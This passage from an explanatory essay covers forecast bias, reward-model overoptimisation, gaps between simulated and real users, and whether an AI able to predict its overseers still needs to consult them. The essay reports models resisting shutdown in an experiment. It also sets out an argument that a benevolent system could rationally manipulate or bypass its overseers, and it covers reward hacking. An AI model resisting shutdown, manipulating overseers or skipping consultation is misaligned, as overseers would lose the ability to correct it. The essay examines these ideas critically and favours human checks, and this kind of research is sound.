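where σ is the standard deviation of true approval, τ is that of the errors, and κ (kappa) is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a version of the formula for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. The overstatement grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

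| Options considered | Winner's true approval | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 points |
| 10 | 55.4% | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 58.9% | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 61.5% | 11.5 points |
| 10,000 | 63.6% | 13.6 points |

A defender of the system can point out that choosing by forecast gives the city a change that 58.9% of residents like (middle column), while choosing at random would give it one that 50% like. If every forecast is equally reliable, the city can't do better than to choose the change with the highest forecast. The inflated forecast then matters only if something depends on the figure itself, such as a rule requiring 60% support before the city can act.

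However, forecasts are rarely equally reliable. Suppose 50 of the changes are familiar, with forecast errors of about 2 points, and 50 are unlike anything the city has tried, with errors of about 10. The highest forecast will nearly always belong to an unfamiliar change, whose true approval will average about 55%. True approval of the familiar change with the highest forecast would average about 60%. So choosing by forecast favours the options the system forecasts least reliably. The city could fix this by moving each forecast towards the average in proportion to its unreliability, but it needs real responses to measure how unreliable each kind of forecast is.

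Repetition makes the problem worse. If the city uses the same model for ten months and replaces the current timetable only when a new one has a higher forecast, it is in effect choosing among 1,000 options. By then the current timetable might have a forecast of 73% but true approval of 61.5%. If the system forecast 70% for a new timetable that 66% of residents would like, the city would still keep the current one. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and treat it as a possible mechanism that they haven't isolated.

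If the errors are instead new each month, perhaps because the provider keeps updating the model, the city can get steadily worse while appearing to improve. Hu and Tang prove this for the case where every proposed change is slightly harmful. Suppose the system evaluates four changes a month, each of which would lower approval by a point, and its errors are typically about 5 points. At least one change will look like an improvement in 89% of months. If the city adopts the most promising change in each of those months, it will lose about 18 points of approval over 20 months, even though the system forecast a gain from every change adopted.

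*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large such an illusion can be. Researchers have designed algorithms that assign refugees to the cities where a model predicts they are most likely to find work, and estimated that these algorithms raise employment by 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial dataset that closely resembled the real data, except that no way of assigning refugees could do better than chance. When they used the model's predictions both to assign refugees and to judge the result, they estimated a gain of about 60%.

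The model's accuracy on held-out data didn't prevent the problem. The researchers also show that using one model to choose and a second to judge can fail, because both may have the same bias. This is a reason not to use one simulated public to check another, especially if both models learned from much the same text. The result doesn't mean that the real algorithms fail. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original teams found gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

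### Reward models

Developers who train chatbots with a reward model choose among far more than 100 options. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as developers optimise more strongly against the reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then used these to pick the best of many answers or to train a chatbot. At first, the scores predicted by the smaller models and the gold scores both rose, but with more optimisation the gold scores fell while the predicted scores kept rising.

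When the small model picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Beyond α/β, the chatbot is worse than it was before.

The winner's curse can't explain the fall by itself, because in the bus example, having more options inflates the forecast more but also leads to a better timetable. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Similarly, if residents have welcomed every extra bus so far, a model may forecast high approval for a bus every minute down a quiet street.

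The obvious remedy is to collect fresh ratings of the new answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. The gold score collapsed in the first round when training went on too long, but not in later rounds if the researchers restarted from the original chatbot each time. Most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. A chatbot that had already over-optimised often failed to recover when the researchers kept training it.

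Training the reward model on more comparisons also helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score a chatbot could reach rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number, and this square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that over-optimisation persists across the main methods of training and selection.

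All three experiments used a gold model in place of people, so they measure how well one predictor matches another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out another source of error, the difference between what raters choose and what they want. Systems that people use probably have both kinds of error.

### AI agents and simulated customers

Companies also use simulated people to test AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing a flight. In a popular test called τ-bench, an agent handles requests to a shop or an airline while another model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the right state.

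*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between tests could mistake that 8.9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria take the customer's part in 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With Americans it averaged 45.2%, but the averages were this close only because larger errors partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time rather than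 60%. The first gap may partly be the winner's curse in reverse, since the agent was probably just unlucky on some of the tasks it failed five times, but that can't easily explain the second gap.

The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated success rates also matched real ones less closely for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants than for speakers of Standard American English. A company that tested its agent on only one generic simulated customer would not see that the agent served some customers worse than others.

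*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once and to stay calm when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also often gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by more than half the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

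The human participants were also role-playing from written instructions about what to ask for. Real customers with their own money at stake might be even less patient.

An easy simulated customer does more damage in training than in testing, because the agent adapts to it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was a model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. AI judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100, and 283 people then compared the assistants on writing tasks.

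| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with simulator trained on real messages | Preferred by people to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with simulator based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points with that simulator, but people liked it no better than the original. A developer who saw only the first column of scores would have thought the two trained assistants were equally good. Using a larger model to play the role did not clearly help either. This is some of the best evidence that a system can appear to improve greatly when judged by its own forecasts without becoming more helpful to people, though it comes from one small assistant and a narrow set of tasks.

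The study also shows that a simulator can be useful if it has learned from enough real behaviour. *MIMESIS* (2026) supports this with a simulator that learned from human conversations. Agents trained with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5, although the comparison included no real users. Variety also seems to help. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), the scores of agents that practised with a very predictable simulator rose while their real competence fell, and a more varied simulator was less prone to this problem.

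Developers would also like to predict when people will trust an AI's answer, so that they can decide how confident it should sound. An earlier study, *Rel-A.I.*, showed 50 people the beginning of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the matter up. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) asked language models the same questions. People relied on the most confident answers 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the topic. The closest model, Phi 3.5 mini answering as a variety of personas, relied on them 66% to 95% of the time. Across all levels of confidence, its rates differed from people's by an average of 20 points. Its estimates of the differences between topics were less accurate than assuming there were none. The study tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the leading models might do better.

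### Forecasts that change the result

Sometimes a decision-maker collects real data and still can't see the mistake, because the forecast helped to bring about the result. Suppose a council predicts that few people will use the 4 a.m. bus next year and runs it only every other day. Cleaners who need to get to work daily find lifts or change jobs, so few people use the bus. The passenger count matches the forecast, and a model retrained on that count will predict even fewer passengers.

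Published forecasts can also affect people directly. Voters may join the side that seems to be winning, or rally to the one that seems to be losing. In 1954 Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public forecast could ever be right if people react to it. Let x be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, and g(x) the share the candidate then receives. The forecast is right if g(x) = x. Both shares lie between 0% and 100%, so if a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the graph of g must meet the line y = x somewhere. At least one forecast would therefore come true if published.

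Suppose 52% of residents would support a congestion charge if they believed support was 50%, and each point the published forecast rises above 50% wins over another 0.4% of residents. Then g(x) = 52 + 0.4(x − 50). If the city publishes 52%, support will be 52.8%, but if it publishes 53.3%, support will be 53.3%.

To find a forecast that will still be right once it is published, the city has to know how people will react to it. More than one forecast may qualify. If people are very keen to join the majority, forecasts of 35% and 65% might both come true, and whoever chose which one to publish would decide the result. The forecast's accuracy would then be weak evidence of what people had thought beforehand.

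Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that developers repeatedly retrain on data the models have influenced. In the example, if a city published each result as its next forecast, the figure would rise from 52% to 52.8%, 53.1% and 53.2%, and settle near 53.3%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way when people's reactions are weak enough and some technical conditions hold. But it may not settle at the best point available. The council's model might settle on an almost empty 4 a.m. bus and predict its passenger numbers perfectly, even though a daily service would have been full.

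A party's private simulation can't sway voters until someone acts on it or talks about it. Interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries that leaders will learn from AI what the public thinks and repeat it to the public, leaving shared political reality with something artificial at its core. Her worry is not yet a finding, but in the Axios case, news coverage has already presented simulated figures as public opinion.

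### Politicians as forecasters

Politicians relied on bad forecasts of public opinion long before they could simulate it. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American politicians what their constituents thought about nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it more than Democrats did.

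These politicians heard from the public through letters, meetings with voters and elections. Broockman and Skovron suggest that the people who contacted them contributed to the error, because Republican citizens had been especially likely to get in touch. Elections probably didn't correct it because a vote is a single response to a candidate's whole record, so a politician who wins learns little about which of nine positions was unpopular.

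The precedent shows that people with strong reasons to understand the public can still misjudge it for years. But it also means that a simulation may be replacing a politician's hunch, which could easily be worse than the simulation.

### How often to check, and whom to ask

Supporters of simulation can reply that periodic checks are enough to break the loop. An organisation can make most decisions by forecast and test some of them on people. Zhou and colleagues recommend something like this for AI agents. Developers would compare many agents using simulated users, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents ranked the same. This seems right in principle, but not every check would catch the errors described above.

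A check has to be large enough to detect the forecast's error. If the city asks 100 residents about a change whose forecast is 8.9 points too high, the margin of error is about ten points, and the difference probably won't be statistically significant. With 500 residents, the margin is about four points, and the city will nearly always detect the error.

The answers also have to be new. Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions into categories, and kept a new version whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of test items. The final score overstated accuracy on other items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Testing the first and last versions on 64 items not used in the selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about six points.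 Similarly, a city that consults the same hundred residents every month will gradually fit its timetable to those hundred people.

How often to check depends mostly on how much harm an undetected mistake would do. If the city checks one decision in ten, chosen at random, it will make nine unchecked decisions on average before the first check. Nine unchecked decisions about posters would do little harm, but nine unchecked cuts to bus services could put many people out of work. Opinion can also change between checks, as it did when Trump's approval rating moved but his rating among Pew's digital twins stayed the same, so a city that checked its model once a year could be wrong for most of the year. The city may also be unable to repair an error it finds late. Wolf and colleagues' failure to rescue some chatbots suggests that the city should keep its old timetable and be ready to go back to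 it.

Random selection matters because any other way of choosing whom or what to check can hide errors. If officials look only at decisions that drew complaints, they will miss people who don't complain, as the politicians seem to have done. If they survey people only about the changes they made, they will find the forecasts that were too high but not the ones that were too low. For example, if the system forecast that 45% of residents would like a change that 65% would actually like, officials would not make the change and so would never survey residents about it.

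The city could cover rejected options by asking 500 residents about 20 randomly chosen changes each, or about 100 answers for each of the 100 changes. In the example above, the gaps between forecasts and answers would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5, from which the city could work out that the system's own errors also have a standard deviation of about 5. It would then know to discount about half of the winning forecast's lead.

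But residents can only say what they expect to feel, and a survey can't reveal whether a forecast came true because the city acted on it. To find that out, the city has to vary what it does. The standard method, which Bastani and colleagues prefer to model-based estimates, uses past decisions that were partly random. If an agency once sent refugees to ten cities by lot, a researcher can judge a new rule by looking only at the refugees who went where the rule would have sent them, and counting each of them ten times. Nobody has to predict what would have happened to the others. The method fails if the agency always followed its forecasts, because then no refugee went anywhere else. It also becomes very imprecise when there are many options. A city that chose one of 100 changes at random every tenth month would try any particular change about once in 83 years.

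Making decisions at random can also harm people. A shop can safely show customers one of two adverts at random, and a city can try out small changes that it can quickly reverse. It would be much harder to justify cutting the 4 a.m. bus on randomly chosen routes to find out whether riders lose their jobs.

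## Whether an AI system that can predict its overseers still needs to ask them

The checks on a city's timetable system assume that officials decide when to survey residents. Officials might let a more capable system decide this itself. AI researchers call the people who review a system's work and can correct it or switch it off its "overseers". These researchers would like powerful systems to consult their overseers before doing anything drastic. But a system that can predict what its overseers would say seems to have little reason to consult them.

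### A committee that never meets

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues published a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, about combining human and AI judgement to supervise AI systems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the Google DeepMind work that the post drew on. A commenter they call Charlie thought that a capable enough AI could do without the humans.

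Charlie argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, and that a good enough AI can predict physical systems. Before an important decision, the AI could therefore predict the committee's response to its proposal and treat that prediction as the committee's feedback. If the prediction is accurate, "actual humans meeting in committee is unnecessary".

Sophie Bridgers, replying on behalf of the post's authors, asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate, and argued that finding out would take some form of human input. If the AI's predictions proved accurate, she said, people could be less involved afterwards, but they would probably have to keep checking, because people's values change and systems drift.

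Charlie and Bridgers agree on more than they seem to. Charlie's conclusion is conditional, and Bridgers accepts much of what would follow if the condition held. They disagree mainly about whether anyone could know that it holds without asking people again.

The fact that the committee is a physical system also helps Charlie less than one might think, because the AI would still have to know what its members had read that week and whom they had talked to. Forecasters likewise predict the weather well only because they keep measuring it. Asking the members may well be the easiest way for the AI to find out what it needs to know.

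Charlie added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one. This seems doubtful, because an accurate prediction would include the members' weakness for flattery. If an AI tried a thousand wordings on a predicted committee, without anyone seeing, and kept the one that won the most votes, it could settle on the same flattering wording that would have worked on the real members.

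### What asking is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show how much a system loses by not asking. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or forbid it. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, a number for how good the result is for her, but it doesn't know that number.

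*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. As far as Rob can tell, the hotel's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, and not booking is worth 0. If Rob books at once, the average value is 10. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve in the 60% of cases where she would like the hotel, and its average value in those cases is 30. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

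In general, if U is the value of the action to the human and she approves it only when U is above zero,

gain from asking = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever U could fall on either side of zero. For the hotel it is 18 − 10 = 8.

Now suppose Rob has a simulation of Alice. If the simulation is perfect, following it is also worth 18, and asking her adds nothing. If it gives the wrong answer in a random 10% of cases, following it is worth

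0.9 × 0.6 × 30 + 0.1 × 0.4 × (−20) = 15.4,

because Rob misses some hotels she would like and books some she wouldn't. Asking Alice would add 2.6. For any random error rate e, asking adds 26e.

The error rate alone doesn't determine what asking is worth, because some mistakes cost more than others:

| Which 10% of cases the simulation gets wrong | What asking Alice would add |
|---|---|
| Hotels she hardly cares about, worth −5 to 5 | 0.25 |
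| A random 10% | 2.6 |
| Hotels she would hate most, worth −40 to −30 | 3.5 |
| Hotels she would love most, worth 50 to 60 | 5.5 |

Rob won't count any of these gains if it treats its simulation as perfect. It will calculate that following the simulation and asking are both worth 18. If the time and annoyance of answering a question lower the value to Alice by 1, Rob will calculate that asking loses 1, when with random errors it would gain 1.6. Alice would dislike about 7% of the hotels Rob booked without asking.

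Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a system with no uncertainty about what a person wants will never ask them if asking has any drawback. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the system won't ask even when asking has no drawback, whether or not its certainty is justified. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a system learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices. A version that kept only its single best guess never left the decision to the person. They conclude that developers should not rely on models that give only a single figure, such as many reward models.

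A system can also stop asking because it is nearly certain. In Neth's variation, the hotel's value to Alice is anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob gains only half a point by asking. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Rob mishears Alice, or that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants, Rob does better, by its own calculation, if it books without asking. In the original example, that chance would have to be above 31%. Sometimes a system is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But the decision depends on the system's estimates of both its own reliability and the person's.

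Alice may also know things that Rob doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot might know a person's utility function exactly and still lack some crucial fact. If Alice heard this morning that her meeting had moved to another city, even a flawless model of her taste in hotels would lead Rob to the wrong one.

The reverse can happen too. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that when an AI has information that the human lacks, it sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose Rob knows that every other hotel in town is full, and can predict that Alice will say no to the expensive one and regret it. Rob could tell her about the other hotels and then ask, but it has to be in contact with her.

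### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. A good simulation of the human could be such a source.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, describes a more general version of this worry, called the problem of fully updated deference. A system that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can from people. This is dangerous because what it has learned might still be wrong.

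The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives an absurd example. Developers try to build an AI that satisfies human preferences, but it considers only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. While it is unsure, it has some reason to let people switch it off, since they would go on to pursue whatever they really want. But it does better by staying on, finding out which theory fits best, and then filling the universe with that object. All three theories are wrong, and the AI can't learn this from any evidence because it gives every other theory a probability of zero.

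The same thing could happen to Rob. Suppose its designers assumed that people book the hotels they enjoy. Alice has booked expensive hotels for years, but only for work, because her employer pays. She now wants a cheap family holiday, and an expensive hotel would be worth −20 to her. From her past bookings, Rob is certain that it would be worth between 25 and 35. Rob calculates that booking is worth 30 and that asking first is worth the same, or 29.7 if there is a 1% chance of mishearing her. So Rob books. If Alice says no before Rob books, Rob can only conclude that it misheard. More records of her work trips won't help, because Rob is wrong about what they mean.

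Yudkowsky adds that a capable system could anticipate this point. If it expects to eventually know better than its overseers, it already has a reason to stop people from switching it off before then.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even a benevolent goal may not prevent a system from manipulating its overseers. If a system regards both its goal and its competence as settled, it will treat a possible override as purely harmful. Suppose it cares equally about a million residents, and a committee of ten can overrule it. Even if manipulating the ten made their lives worthless, total welfare would fall by only about ten parts in a million. If the system expected to raise everyone's welfare by 1% by avoiding the committee's mistakes, its calculation would strongly favour manipulation, and a system that predicts the committee well would know how to manipulate it. Clark's argument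 doesn't apply to a system that expects its overseers to catch some of its errors, and he accepts that people disagree about how common settled goals are in real systems.

### Is a wrong model the real fault?

Russell, who leads the Berkeley research centre behind this approach, had several replies, which Astral Codex Ten published with Yudkowsky's answers. In one, he argued that the problem in the paperclip example comes from a bad starting assumption, not from uncertainty. The AI is certain of something false only because somebody gave the truth a probability of zero, which nobody should do. If the AI were properly uncertain, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

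The calculation for Alice's holiday supports him. If Rob assigned even a 2% probability to the theory that she books expensive hotels only because her employer pays, it would calculate that asking was worth more than booking, despite the chance of mishearing her. Even a small genuine doubt can therefore make a system ask, provided that asking is very little trouble.

Yudkowsky replied that a system stops gathering evidence when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He also believes that any rule people can currently write for learning human values would end up far from those values. In his view, even a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to correct, which is different from one that people could correct if they had made a mistake.

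Russell also argued that small errors needn't matter. If an AI with a slightly wrong goal still gave people 99.9% of the best possible result, they would probably be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. He is surely right about errors that make the result only slightly worse. But an AI could also learn 999 of the thousand things that residents care about and miss that cleaners have to reach work by five. The cleaners could then lose their jobs because of its timetable, even though it was nearly right about what people value.

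Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody could correct. Russell seems right that such a model would be the underlying fault. But people would still need an off switch, since they want one partly in case they have made this kind of mistake. Neth makes a similar point. The off-switch approach was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If people's answers can be misleading, designers have to get the system's starting assumptions right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

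Another reply is that people's attempts to intervene are evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares an AI to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. If people urgently ask an AI to shut down, it should think disaster is more likely if it continues. This argument works well for a system that didn't expect the request. If it predicted approval and people object, its model of them was wrong. But a system that predicted the objection learns nothing from it, and one that is certain what people want will attribute their objection to confusion.

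Thorstad also finds little evidence so far that AI systems would resist shutdown when it matters. In the most comprehensive study he discusses, by Schlatter and colleagues, 13 models were working through maths problems when they learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The study tested whether models would give up an unfinished task, not whether they stop deferring to people once they can predict them.

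### Deferring without being uncertain

Some researchers want AI systems to accept correction even when the systems have nothing left to learn. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes deference as leaving certain decisions to humans, possibly even when the system believes it knows better than they do what they will later prefer. It compares this to a doctor who is confident that an alert patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep, but leaves the decision to him. The paper also warns against too much deference, since many people could die if an AI running a city's electricity grid let a single person shut it down.

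In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences, meaning that they have no preference between some pairs of outcomes. Such an agent would prefer doing a task well to doing it badly in the same amount of time, but would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a year. It would therefore have no reason to make sacrifices to stop people from switching it off. Clark accepts that his argument doesn't apply to such agents.

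It is less clear that such an agent would stay this way. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with incomplete preferences could do better by its own standards if it made them more complete. It might then begin to care about being switched off. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* responds with formal conditions meant to ensure that an agent avoids foreseeably harming its own interests while remaining willing to shut down.

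Thorstad objects to how much an agent loses by being neutral. Researchers have trained simple agents to collect coins in a game while remaining neutral about how long the game lasts. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or press a button that extends the game and collect 100. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent extends the game every time and gets 100. The neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins.

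Benavoli and colleagues think developers should allow for incomplete preferences in people too. Suppose a resident can't say whether she would rather have a quieter street or a more frequent bus. If a survey forces her to choose, she may pick the street in March and the bus in May. A system that assumes she has a settled ranking will conclude that she makes mistakes, which gives it less reason to consult her. If the survey lets her say she can't choose, the system can learn that she has two competing aims. Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter rule for shutdown. An instruction to shut down would take absolute priority over the system's other tasks, so no predicted benefit could outweigh it.

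These methods might make a system accept correction, but they wouldn't necessarily make it ask for any. An agent that lets people switch it off will still act on its predictions until somebody objects. If its simulation of the residents is wrong and nobody surveys them, the officials who can switch it off may not know they have a reason to.

### Evidence from outside the predictor

Charlie is right that if a prediction is accurate, the decision-maker doesn't need the real answer for information, just as Rob learns nothing by asking Alice when its simulation of her is perfect. But people may still have a right to make the decision themselves, and accuracy doesn't settle that question of consent and authority.

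But Rob can't tell how accurate the simulation is from the simulation alone. Asking is worth 26e, so Rob needs a good estimate of e to calculate that value. If Rob asked the simulated Alice whether she was a good likeness, her answer would come from the same data and assumptions as all her others. A second simulation could share the first one's faults. Rob needs evidence that depends on the real Alice, which could be her answer to a question or something she does, such as checking out of the hotel after one night.

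If the simulation is wrong in a random 10% of cases, comparing it with 30 real answers has a 96% chance of revealing at least one mistake. Testing a simulation for hotel bookings therefore takes fairly little effort, and if the simulation passes, Rob can reasonably ask less often.

The same test is much harder to pass when a mistake would be serious. Suppose it costs $10,000 to convene a committee, and wrongly approving a plan would cost $10 million. The committee should then meet unless the chance that the prediction wrongly approves the plan is below one in a thousand. To be 95% confident of this from past verdicts, the developers would need about 3,000 predictions on similar plans without a mistake, and a real committee would have to meet about 3,000 times to check them.

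The people running the test would also have to choose the cases themselves, after the system had committed to its predictions. Bridgers warns that even an AI that predicted people perfectly could learn to deceive them and could behave differently in use than in training. Test results that the system selected or reported itself would not rule out either problem.

For the most serious decisions, there may be no similar cases on which to test predictions. Neth uses Russell's example of an AI that is quite confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also permanently turn the sky orange. Nobody can check a simulated committee against thousands of real verdicts on plans like that, so the real committee has to meet.
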